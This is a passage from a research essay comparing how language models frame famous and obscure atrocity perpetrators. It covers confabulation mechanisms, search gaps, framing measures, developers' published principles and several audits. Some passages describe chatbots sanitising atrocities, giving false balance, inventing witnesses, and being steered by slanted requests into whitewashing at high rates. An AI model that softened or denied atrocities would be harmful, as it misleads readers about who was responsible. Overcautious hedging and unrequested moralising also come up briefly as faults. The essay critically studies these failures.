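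None of these results is broken down by how well known the subject is. Fable 5.2's 79% could combine near-perfect recall of famous people with poor recall of obscure ones, or recall could be similar for both groups. Calderon and colleagues' results by popularity make the first possibility more likely.

### How a half-known name leads to confabulation

Whether a model declines to answer or guesses seems to depend partly on an internal signal that marks a name as familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one kind of thing. Some features responded to films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others to ones it could not.

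The researchers then switched these features on artificially. The "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about things it knew, and the "known" feature made it invent facts about things it didn't know. The features came from the version of the model that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, so that training apparently used a signal that was already there.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when somebody asks the model a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the first group, and the model answers. It answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated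 the "known answer" features, it answered that Batkin played chess.

This explains how a half-known name could lead a model to confabulate. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers. The signal responds to how familiar the person is, even when the question is about a particular fact.

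If that is right, confabulation may be worst for moderately famous people. A model would answer correctly about Himmler and decline to answer about a village policeman it had never come across. It could invent a career for Jeckeln, whose name it might recognise without recalling much about him. Llama's LLMpedia article, which put him at the Battle of Jutland, looks like an example, though an imperfect one, because the project's software prompted the model for an entire article and gave it little opportunity to decline.

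There is still little evidence for a peak in the middle. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between, which matter most here. Both studies also used older models that were not the largest of their time, and a developer could since have trained a model to check for the particular fact as well as the name.

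Fame for something else could also suppress a refusal. A model that has learned a great deal about Albert Speer's buildings would recognise his name, and that recognition would suppress a refusal just as effectively if the question were about forced labour.

### What search repairs and what it leaves broken

Search can help a great deal with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones. Without the paragraph, they did worse on rare facts. Supplying three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also improved the results, mostly for rare facts, although the search was slightly worse at finding rare facts than common ones.

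In that experiment, Wikipedia always contained the answer. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) found that information scattered over many websites is harder to find. It tested models on 400 politicians, half of them American legislators and half cabinet members from other countries. Zhu gave each model a team of search agents, with one to plan the work and another to look things up, and had the team reconstruct each politician's life. The score counted only facts missing from Wikipedia.

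The best model in Zhu's setup, Grok 4 Fast, missed events much more often than it reported incorrect ones. Of the events it reported, 89% were correct for the Americans and 87% for the others, but it found only 70% of the known events for the Americans and 62% for the others. The 70% and 62% are probably too high, because the list of known events left out any that all the search agents had missed.

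Most models did worse on politicians outside the United States. Zhu reports a drop of up to about 40% in some settings, though the largest drop in the main results is about 19%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on the non-American politicians when it started from their Wikipedia articles. These were fast, cheap models from 2025, and better ones would presumably find more.

In an account of a perpetrator's life, missing events can be as serious as false ones. A search agent could correctly find Ruggiu's job in Belgium, his move to Kigali and his months at the radio station but miss his conviction. The result would be much like the sanitised career summary described earlier. PolitNuggets doesn't show how likely this is, since it covers facts such as posts, party roles and education. A conviction may be easier to find than the month a minister took office, because newspapers report convictions.

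Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may ignore a search tool when it needs one. A half-familiar name could therefore make the model less likely to decline to answer and less likely to look the person up.

Sometimes a search returns mostly unreliable sources. This happens in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, examined whether chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, several times each and from two countries, and collected 416 answers.

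Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false story, and 34 cited a Pravda website. Almost all of these citations came from questions about very specific claims that reputable media had not covered, rather than well-known falsehoods that journalists had widely debunked. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited these websites because there was little else to cite, not because Russia had successfully planted material in their training text. The audit used only 13 questions, and the chatbots are now well over a year out of date, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to any subject with few good sources.

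Most answers that cited a Pravda website did not endorse the story. Many warned that it was unverified, but about a third presented the website as one side of conflicting reports, a form of false balance. Something similar could easily happen with an obscure perpetrator. Anyone who searches for Ruggiu can find the tribunal's judgment, but if a local court convicted a man and nobody put the judgment online, the most detailed page about him may be one his defenders wrote.

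## What counts as judging a wrongdoer, and whether a model should

Even when a model has found the right facts about Jeckeln, its wording can make him look like a murderer or a bystander. To compare how models describe famous and obscure perpetrators, a researcher has to break moral framing into parts that two readers would mark the same way.

### Five things to check in an answer

Most of the framing comes down to five questions:

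- Does the answer name the crime?
- Is the perpetrator the grammatical agent, meaning the one who does the deed in the sentence?
- Does the answer give the scale, such as the number of victims?
- Does it contain an evaluative word, such as "horrific"?
- Does it hedge an established fact, for example by writing that Jeckeln "allegedly" ordered a massacre?

The invented sentences below describe the shootings at Kamianets-Podilskyi less and less clearly.

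| Sentence | Crime named? | Jeckeln responsible? | Scale | Passive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In August 1941 Friedrich Jeckeln directed the murder of 23,600 Jews at Kamianets-Podilskyi. | Yes | Yes | Exact | 0 |
| In August 1941, 23,600 Jews were murdered at Kamianets-Podilskyi, where Friedrich Jeckeln commanded the SS and police. | Yes | Implied | Exact | 1 |
| In August 1941 thousands of Jews died at Kamianets-Podilskyi while Friedrich Jeckeln was in Ukraine. | No | No | Vague | 0 |
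| In August 1941 Friedrich Jeckeln conducted security operations near Kamianets-Podilskyi. | No | No | None | 0 |

A fact-checker would have to pass the first three sentences and might pass the fourth, so testing only for accuracy could easily miss the difference between them.

None of the sentences hedges or uses a condemning adjective, but the first two contain the word "murder", which both describes a killing and condemns it. Researchers need to decide beforehand whether such words count as evaluative. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, looked for moralising statements in chatbots' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. They counted negative evaluations such as "hideous", appeals to remember the event, and phrases such as "dark chapter in history". Two people independently coded a quarter of the answers. Their agreement averaged 0.93 on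 Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so people can recognise moralising fairly reliably.

One drawback of this scheme is that the researchers' examples of moralising include answers that only call an atrocity a "tragedy", a word that also applies to an earthquake. An answer could therefore count as moralising without mentioning that anybody was to blame.

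### Counting passive sentences

The last column of the table uses a measure of grammatical agency from *Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025). A program called a parser labels the subject of each verb as active or passive, and the measure is the number of passive subjects divided by the number of active ones. In the second sentence, "Jews" is a passive subject and "Jeckeln" is an active one, which gives 1 ÷ 1 = 1.

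The researchers had GPT-4o retell 197 events that took place between January 2000 and February 2025. For each event, the model spoke once as a person directly affected and once as someone further away, such as an analyst or a diplomat. The researchers subtracted the distant speaker's passive ratio from the affected speaker's. The average difference was 0.025, so the people directly affected used slightly more passives. For single events, the difference ranged from −0.485 to 0.614.

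The small average could hide two opposite tendencies, because the "directly affected" group included both people who suffered harm and people who were in control. In the retelling of a missile test, the directly affected speaker was a North Korean military official, who said that the launch "was carried out with precision". In the retelling of a mine collapse in Afghanistan, it was a survivor, who spoke almost entirely in the active voice. Lamia and colleagues suggest that institutional speakers use the passive to deflect blame. That would matter for a study of perpetrators, but the evidence comes mainly from the ten events with the largest differences.

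The ratio is also a poor measure of whether an answer blames the right person. The euphemism in the fourth sentence scores 0, the same as the clear attribution in the first. "Jeckeln was hanged in Riga" would raise the ratio without hiding anything he did. Lamia and colleagues acknowledge that the parser can misread complex sentences and cannot detect passivity that comes from the way a story is told. In their own reading of the missile example, they mistake "was a demonstration" for a passive. A better method for perpetrators would be to find each mention of the killing and check whether the answer identifies who was responsible.

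### Whether a model should condemn

An atrocity is hard to describe accurately without condemning it. In international law, genocide means killing people, or committing certain other acts against them, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Anyone who writes that Ruggiu incited genocide is therefore accusing him of something terrible. "He encouraged violence" would sound more neutral but be less accurate.

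The historian Bret Devereaux defends moral judgement more broadly in *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)* (2023). He argues that nobody can write history without values, since even choosing which truths to pursue depends on them. He adds that historians who seemed to make no judgements had usually just left theirs unstated. Johann Gustav Droysen and William Tarn, for example, lived in imperial monarchies and admired the empire of Alexander the Great. Devereaux thinks most people who ask a historian about a historical figure want to know what they themselves should think of that person. He recommends first setting out the facts as impartially as possible, then giving a judgement and stating the standard behind it.

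Devereaux sees limited use in judging people only by the standards of their own time. Jeckeln's superiors in the SS wanted the massacres he organised, but that counts against the SS rather than in his favour.

Devereaux was writing about historians, however, who put their names to their judgements and whose colleagues can challenge them. In a chapter of Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues' *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (2026), Todd Presner and his team at the University of California, Los Angeles, write that historians answer to their discipline, to communities that remember the events and to the dead. Nobody can hold a language model responsible in any of these ways, they write. Makhortykh and colleagues add that moralising can make chatbots appear to have a moral authority they lack, which makes it easier to manipulate users' opinions.

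Quite a few people could be affected. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of about 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, in which 18.6% of American respondents and 12.7% of German ones reported using chatbots to get information about the Holocaust.

The other complaint is about quality. Presner's team finds that models favour tidy lessons, hopeful endings about resilience, and overused metaphors such as "humanity's darkest chapter". The team compares the effect to stock footage in a film, which adds atmosphere but obscures the particulars of the event. Makhortykh and colleagues worry that attaching the same abstract statements to very different atrocities erases historical nuance. For example, a closing sentence about the importance of tolerance would fit both the Rumbula massacre and Ruggiu's broadcasts, but a reader would learn nothing about either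 from it.

Presner's team also lists sanitised language among the faults of model-written history. An answer can easily sanitise and moralise at once, by calling a massacre "events" and then ending with a moral lesson, which is no substitute for saying who killed whom.

Someone who accepts these criticisms might prefer that a model state plain facts and leave the judgement to the reader. This is persuasive for Jeckeln, since anyone who reads that he had 23,600 people shot in two days can judge him without help. It is less persuasive for Ruggiu. He never struck a blow himself, and an answer that said so without explaining what his broadcasts were for would make him seem almost harmless. Choosing which other facts to include is a judgement, much as Devereaux argues.

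The two sides are closer than they first appear, because the critics mostly object to sermons and clichés and give no reason to leave out the crime or the person responsible. A model could also avoid claiming its own authority by reporting someone else's judgement, such as a tribunal's finding that Ruggiu was guilty of inciting genocide. This works less well for Jeckeln, because a Soviet military tribunal convicted him, and Soviet courts of that period were not known for fair trials. The better evidence against him is in German wartime reports and historians' work. For perpetrators whom no court tried, a model would have to rely entirely on historians.

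### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they want their models to follow, but not most of the examples and ratings they use in training. The claim by Presner's team that the ethical guardrails of language models are not public is therefore only partly true.

OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A question about an obscure war criminal is a good example. The new version has five core values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and care includes following relevant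 social and professional norms. Which profession's norms apply matters for an answer about a perpetrator, because Devereaux's norms for historians allow open judgement, while encyclopedias usually avoid it.

OpenAI was more specific on this point in an earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), from October of that year. It asked models to answer most moral questions by giving relevant context without taking a stance, but to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with an older one and called the two philosophically and practically similar. OpenAI therefore probably still wants a model to say that genocide is wrong when asked. The October 2026 revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, including rules about tone.

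In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains its general reticence by saying that if models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about obeying instructions, not describing history, but the worry resembles the one about moral authority.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and uses in training them, makes a similar distinction. It asks Claude to be even-handed and to keep its opinions to itself mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree. It also asks Claude to avoid false balance and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the typical faults of an overcautious model.

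Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's principles, a model should be willing to call Jeckeln's shootings murder. Anthropic's would discourage it from adding a lecture. Much between those two is open to interpretation. When somebody asks only who Jeckeln was, one reader could see the word "horrific" as part of a truthful description and another could see it as unrequested moralising. A model trained on such principles might decide this differently for different wrongdoers, but nothing in the principles suggests that fame is a good reason to.

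### Why fame should not decide

Makhortykh and colleagues propose a standard for how AI systems should frame sensitive history, which they think may first require agreement on what good behaviour would look like. Makhortykh and Sydorova had raised the same problem in an earlier essay, which began a debate among Holocaust educators, researchers and artists. When the University of Sussex announced the debate's closing discussion, it asked whether a "North Star" for the use of AI in Holocaust memory could exist and whether we should look for one.

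People on both sides could accept a more modest standard without settling that question. A model should treat like cases alike. It may condemn perpetrators in strong terms, or it may stick to the facts, but it should do the same for obscure perpetrators as for famous ones whose crimes were similar. In symbols,

P(E | c, f) = P(E | c)

E is some part of the framing, such as an evaluative word, and P is the probability that an answer contains it. c stands for the morally relevant features of the case, including the crime, the person's role, how certain the person's guilt is and the number of victims, and f stands for fame. The equation means that once the features of the case are fixed, fame doesn't change the probability that the answer contains E.

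*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test models' moral abilities. It found that 52 compared a model's verdicts with a reference answer, while only 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent. It argues for more attention to consistency and reasonableness, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot should volunteer the judgment that genocide is wrong, even though hardly any of them dispute the judgment itself.

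Snoswell and colleagues also point out that nearly all the tests highlight what is morally important in the situations they describe. The question "Who was Georges Ruggiu?" highlights nothing, so a model has to work out that the broadcasts matter more than the social work.

Consistency is not enough, because a model that described every perpetrator as a "controversial figure" would satisfy the equation. The standard should therefore also require that, for every perpetrator, an answer names the crime, says who was responsible and states established facts without hedging. Critics of moralising should be able to accept this minimum, since it requires only facts.

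A model may also have too little information about an obscure perpetrator to meet the minimum. It should then say so, because condemning someone based on a half-familiar name would be worse than treating them unequally. The fair comparison is between answers that contain equally serious facts. If a model calls one man's conviction for genocide "horrific" and reports another's in neutral terms, missing information cannot explain the difference.

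Himmler had far more power than Jeckeln and was responsible for far more deaths, so a model could reasonably describe him in stronger terms. A closer match for Ruggiu is Julius Streicher, the publisher of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, whom the Nuremberg tribunal convicted of crimes against humanity for inciting the persecution and murder of Jews. This match is still imperfect, because Streicher published his paper for more than twenty years and never repented, while Ruggiu broadcast for months and pleaded guilty. A researcher would need many pairs so that such differences could average out.

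### Disputed guilt, acquittal and perpetrators who were victims

Stepan Bandera led a wing of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists, fought for independence from the Soviet Union and for a time collaborated with the Nazis. Members of his movement killed Jews and Poles during the war, but the Germans detained Bandera from July 1941 until 1944, and people still argue about how far he was personally responsible. Makhortykh and colleagues note that the Kremlin uses the memory of his movement to demonise Ukrainians. Much of the writing about him is therefore propaganda, and some of the rest glorifies him.

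A hedge is accurate here if it covers only Bandera's own part in the movement's crimes. An answer should state the crimes themselves without qualification. A model should be equally careful about the leader of an obscure militia whose men committed massacres while he was in prison, even though few people would complain if it were careless.

Acquittal on appeal is a different problem, because the legal outcome is clear but old reports of the conviction still circulate. The Rwanda tribunal convicted Protais Zigiranyirazo, a brother-in-law of Rwanda's former president, of genocide in 2008. The appeals judges acquitted him in November 2009 because the trial judges had mishandled the evidence for his alibi. Similarly, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina of war crimes and crimes against humanity in 2011 and acquitted him on appeal in 2012. Gotovina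 is a national hero to many Croats, and his acquittal was front-page news.

In fairness, an answer about either man should mention his acquittal, which a model could more easily omit for Zigiranyirazo. An acquittal does not prove innocence, and historians may still hold someone responsible on other evidence. But an answer that relies on those historians should say so and not present a reversed conviction as if it still stood.

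Dominic Ongwen was both a perpetrator and a victim. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted him when he was about nine, and he rose to command one of its brigades. In 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted him of 61 war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judges took his abduction into account when they set the sentence, but they did not treat it as an excuse for his crimes. A good answer would likewise include both the abduction and the crimes, because the abduction is relevant to judging him but does not excuse what he did.

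Thomas Kwoyelo's history is similar to Ongwen's, but he is less well known outside Uganda. The same group abducted him as a boy, he also became a commander, and a Ugandan court sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024. If a model mentioned the abduction for Ongwen but not for Kwoyelo, it would be treating the more obscure man more harshly. A study that checked only whether the model failed to condemn either man would not detect this difference.

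## What audits of famous and lesser-known atrocities found

In an audit, researchers ask a model a fixed set of questions and check its answers against what historians have established. Three audits allow a comparison of better-known and lesser-known atrocities. They mostly cover events rather than people, so they offer only indirect evidence about how models judge Jeckeln and Ruggiu. None of them measured how often its subjects appear in training text or on Wikipedia.

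In September 2023 Makhortykh and colleagues, whose test for moralising statements appears in the previous section, questioned three chatbots about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. In November 2024 Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, including Makhortykh, asked five models about four genocides for *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (2025). Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested five models on HistoricalMisinfo, their collection of 500 events that governments or political movements have tried to misrepresent, such as Stalin's antisemitic campaigns.

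| | Makhortykh and colleagues | Ulloa and colleagues | Ortu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Atrocities in wartime Ukraine | Four genocides | 500 events, 45 countries and regions |
| Questions | 74 | 36 | 5,500 |
| Languages | English, Ukrainian, Russian | English and one other for each genocide | English |
| Answers | 666 | 370 | 27,500 |
| Grading | Two human coders | Yes or no, against experts' answers | Three language models |

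All the models tested in these audits are out of date. Makhortykh and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bard and Bing Chat no longer exist under those names, so their accuracy figures are outdated. Ulloa and colleagues used some of the best models of late 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ortu and colleagues chose medium-sized models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini, partly to keep costs down.

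### Four genocides in English

Ulloa and colleagues compared language models' answers about the Holocaust with their answers about the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the Khmer Rouge's mass killings in Cambodia and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. Experts wrote nine questions about each atrocity, mostly based on deniers' claims. One was whether the greed of Ukrainian peasants caused the Holodomor. The models had to answer yes or no and justify the answer.

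The models got 37 of the 370 answers wrong, or 10%. Error counts for different atrocities are almost the same once they are split by language, though the totals seem to support the researchers' contrast between widely documented events like the Holocaust (five errors) and less well represented ones like the Cambodian genocide (20 errors).

| Genocide | Wrong in English | Wrong in the other language |
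|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 1 of 45 | 1 of 45 (Ukrainian) |
| Holocaust | 2 of 45 | 3 of 45 (German) |
| Cambodia | 2 of 45 | 18 of 55 (Khmer) |
| Rwanda | 5 of 45 | 5 of 45 (French) |

In English, the models did equally well on Cambodia and the Holocaust. They did best on the Holodomor, which is surely less well known than the Holocaust in most of the world. But with numbers this small, a modest gap could easily have gone unnoticed. Two errors in 45 answers are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

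Rwanda looks worse than the others mainly because of one question, which was whether the Rwanda tribunal had convicted Théoneste Bagosora, a senior defence official, of conspiracy to commit genocide. The tribunal convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity but not of conspiracy, and deniers use this to argue that nobody planned the genocide. Most of the models wrongly answered yes. The paper's text gives six wrong answers out of eight, but five models each answered in two languages, which makes ten answers. The overall total of 37 adds up only if eight of the ten were wrong, so the table above uses eight. Without this question, Rwanda would have one error in 40 English answers.

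Models may have gotten the Bagosora question wrong because it was difficult rather than because he is obscure. The audit asked no comparable question about a Nazi, such as whether the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Albert Speer of conspiracy. The tribunal did not, and a model might well get that wrong too, despite Speer's fame. The models that erred about Bagosora also exaggerated his guilt rather than minimizing it, although he was guilty of worse.

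Several of the Holocaust errors were closer to pedantry than denial. Gemini's German answer called an estimate of 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp exaggerated because a more exact figure was 78,000. Llama's German answer rejected the word "genocide" for the killing of Jews "in 1930-1950" because the right dates were 1933 to 1945. Gemini's English answer on Majdanek was more troubling because it claimed that many historians now thought 80,000 was too high, although the camp's own museum gives that figure.

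One expected answer in the Cambodian set is probably a misprint. The paper's list of questions gives "no" as the right answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, but a footnote in the same paper says the Khmer Rouge tribunal found that they did. The researchers also criticise other answers for overlooking that finding. If they really marked by the list, at least four of the five models must have denied a proven genocide in English and received credit for it, because at least one of the two English errors on Cambodia was on a different question.

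Even a perfect score on this test would be weak evidence that a model knows about obscure perpetrators. All four genocides are famous, and each question names the event and usually the accusation, so a model only has to recognise a claim as true or false. Calderon and colleagues found with their multiple-choice questions that recognition is easier than recall. A model that correctly denies that peasants' greed caused the Holodomor might still fail to name anybody who enforced the grain seizures in a particular district.

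Yes-or-no marking can also miss bad framing. Ulloa and colleagues read the justifications only for wrong answers, and they acknowledge that correct answers might come with misleading statements too. The marking could also count a response as wrong even though its explanation is right. When asked in Ukrainian whether the famine affected Ukraine in the same way as other Soviet republics, Gemini answered yes but then explained why Ukraine's situation was unique.

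### The language of the question

The models got about a third of the Khmer answers wrong. Some of these errors reflected poor language ability rather than gaps in historical knowledge, because Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, could barely handle Khmer. When asked whether the Vietnamese had perpetrated the Cambodian genocide, it answered "Angkor Wat", the name of a temple. When the researchers repeated the whole test in March 2025, six of Mixtral's wrong Khmer answers had become right. Only 14 of the 370 answers across all models and languages changed between the two runs, so chance variation probably explains little of the overall pattern.

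The other models made more recognisable mistakes. Claude wrote in Khmer that "genocide" was not entirely the right word, because the Khmer Rouge had not intended to kill a specific ethnic group. Llama blamed the genocide on the Vietnamese and used a derogatory Khmer word for them.

Ulloa and colleagues cite estimates that Khmer accounts for about 0.12% of web content, compared with 20% for English. But a smaller share doesn't always mean more errors, since the models made fewer errors in Ukrainian, at 0.44%, than in German, which has about four times that share. Either errors increase only when a language's share is below Ukrainian's, or something particular to Khmer or to Cambodian history made the questions harder.

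Nobody asked the models about the Holocaust in Khmer, so the audit cannot show why they got a third of the Khmer answers about Cambodia wrong. A similar error rate on the Holocaust would have meant the language was the cause, while good answers would have meant the cause was what people have written about Cambodia, at least in Khmer.

Makhortykh and colleagues avoided this problem by asking every question in all three languages. Accuracy varied a great deal by language, but not in a consistent direction. Bard gave almost twice as many inaccurate answers in Russian as in English or Ukrainian, while Bing Chat had the most trouble with Ukrainian. On atrocities against Ukrainians, ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers in Ukrainian and did substantially better in the other languages, although one might expect Ukrainian sources to cover those crimes best.

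On specific massacres of Poles, the accuracy of ChatGPT and Bing Chat dropped in other languages but not in Russian. The researchers suggest that Russian documents in the training text may describe these killings more accurately. A study conducted only in English would have found the drop and might have attributed it to the massacres' obscurity.

The two problems are likely to coincide for an obscure perpetrator. The people most interested in the commander of a provincial Khmer Rouge prison are probably Cambodians, who would ask about him in Khmer, and few people have written about him in any language.

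### From Babi Yar to Liubar

Among these audits, Makhortykh and colleagues' comparison within the Holocaust in Ukraine comes closest to a fair test of the effect of fame. They asked general questions, such as about the number of victims or the responsibility of particular groups, and then asked about three episodes of 1941: the massacre at Babi Yar, the pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in Liubar, a small town west of Kyiv.

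In English, about 70% of Bard's and ChatGPT's answers to the general questions were accurate. Accuracy was lower for the specific episodes, usually because of the answers about Lviv and Liubar. Answers about Babi Yar were mostly right. The victims, country and year are the same in all three cases, so fame is a much more natural explanation for the difference here than in a comparison between Cambodia and the Holocaust.

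The three crimes also differed in other ways. The number of people shot at Babi Yar comes from the killers' own report, while historians' estimates for the Lviv pogrom vary widely. The pogrom is also politically sensitive, because local people took part in it and the extent to which Ukrainian nationalists organised it has long been disputed. Liubar is the better example of a crime that is simply obscure, but a handful of questions about one small town is limited evidence, and the researchers asked each question only once in each language.

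General questions about the killing of Poles again produced more accurate answers than specific ones. Questions about atrocities against Ukrainians got the fewest accurate answers. Bard answered only about 10% of them correctly in Russian, as did Bing Chat in Ukrainian.

Wrong answers were often made up, as the research on recall would predict. Bard added false details, including quotations from witnesses who never existed, in response to more than half of the questions. In Ukrainian, it claimed that the Lviv pogrom was the only time Ukrainians took part in killing Jews. This false claim also sanitises the history, because it exonerates every Ukrainian auxiliary who helped with shootings elsewhere.

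### Sanitisation and false balance on a four-point scale

Ortu and colleagues looked more closely at how answers go wrong. For each of their 500 events, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account based on claims by governments or ideological movements. A language model then wrote eleven requests about the event in different formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a fact check. The requests were neutral and did not mention bias or revisionism.

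Three LLM judges (language models used as graders) first decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. Each judge then gave the answers that failed this test a score from 1 to 4. The invented examples below apply the scale to Ruggiu.

| Score | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presents the revisionist account as true | Ruggiu was a journalist who warned Rwandans about an invasion and went to prison for it. |
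| 2 | Sanitisation: omits or softens the grave facts | Ruggiu worked for a Kigali radio station during the violence of 1994. |
| 3 | False balance: treats both accounts as equally valid | Some call Ruggiu a propagandist for genocide, while others see a journalist doing his job. |
| 4 | Mostly factual, with mild hedging or small errors | Ruggiu's broadcasts arguably helped to incite the genocide against the Tutsi. |

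The share of answers that were not aligned with the factual account ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of these non-aligned answers, depending on the model, endorsed the revisionist account outright. Out of every 1,000 answers from GPT-4.1-mini, about 115 were not aligned. Roughly 63 of those were sanitised, 33 were falsely balanced, 19 were mostly factual and one was fully revisionist.

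Ortu and colleagues describe sanitisation as the dominant failure in every model, although their figures show that Grok-3-mini was more prone to false balance, which made up 44.7% of its failures. A reader may notice when a chatbot denies an obscure atrocity, but sanitisation is probably harder to spot, because an answer that calls a genocide "population displacement during conflict", the researchers' own example, sounds like an encyclopedia.

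Failure rates varied widely with the format of the request. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, commemorative speeches and debate arguments, and lowest for fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters. A 280-character post has little room for the grave facts. The debate format required one paragraph on each side of a disputed claim, so some of the false balance in those responses came from following instructions. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a caption about Jeckeln may therefore get a softer account than somebody who asks it to check a claim about him.

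Some answers failed because the model did not know which event the request was about. One request for a museum label described the subject only as a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, meaning the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym in the Urals. The model instead wrote about a dam burst that it had made up, so it would be odd to say that it softened the event by leaving out radiation.

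The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. One judge classed 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers as non-factual, and another classed 28.2% that way. All three judges ranked Mistral-7B worst and Grok-3-mini best, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates. The researchers also had five people annotate 30 answers. The judges' majority verdict matched the human majority 86% of the time, but 30 answers out of 27,500 is a small sample, and no professional historian took part.

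Ortu and colleagues also wrote a second set of requests that pushed for the revisionist account, for instance by asking for a post defending a country against "false accusations". These requests raised the share of non-factual answers to between 81% and 97%. The researchers report these rates by model and not by country, so the results don't show whether it is easier to get a model to whitewash an obscure crime than a famous one.

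Human experts have found a similar vagueness in chatbots' answers. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, 2026) describes a study in which specialists scored the free versions of eight chatbots on 30 topics in 15 countries during 2025. On West Papua, an Indonesian region with a long-running independence conflict, the chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" and did not fully convey the many allegations of abuse by the security forces. But on the persecution of gay and transgender people in Egypt, several described police entrapment and forced medical examinations in detail.

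Dragomir thinks the difference comes from documentation, since human rights organisations have written about the Egyptian cases for decades. This fits the idea of a fame gap, although average scores differed only slightly between subjects. Historical memory and corruption scored 3.98 out of 5 and social policy 4.13. Scores varied more between chatbots, with Grok averaging 4.59 and Meta AI 3.63.

Research on current conflicts has also found false balance. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) used simulated multi-turn conversations instead of single questions. The five most frequent failures it found include presenting two sides where law or evidence establishes clear responsibility, and treating atrocity denial as a legitimate point of view.

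### Germany, Russia, Guinea and Iran

HistoricalMisinfo covers enough countries for a rough comparison between heavily and lightly documented histories. Ortu and colleagues deliberately included Guinea as an example of limited documentation. Its first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, ruled from independence in 1958 until 1984 and imprisoned and killed many of his opponents, but few people outside West Africa know much about this. Seven countries account for 84% of the events:

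| Country | Events | Answers not aligned with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 50 | 38.4% |
| North Korea | 40 | 22.1% |
| Philippines | 30 | 19.9% |
| China | 100 | 17.8% |
| Japan | 50 | 15.6% |
| Russia and the Soviet Union | 76 | 12.2% |
| Germany | 75 | 11.4% |

The models failed more than three times as often on Guinea as on Germany. The Guinean figure is based on 2,750 answers about 50 events, so bad luck with a few questions cannot explain the difference. This difference is the best evidence in these three audits that models give worse accounts of little-known wrongdoing.

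But Guinea is only one country, and it differs from Germany in more than fame. Much of the writing about it is in French, while all the requests were in English. Some of its entries concern propaganda and cultural policy, where the wrongdoing is less obvious than in a massacre. The data may also be poorer. For example, one entry's title dates Guinea's Cultural Revolution to 1960, but its description gives 1968.

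The judges could also have contributed. They were instructed to accept correct details that were missing from the reference account, which required them to recognise that those details were correct. If they had little information about Guinea, they may have rejected good answers or missed sanitised ones. Only people who know Guinean history could check which happened more often.

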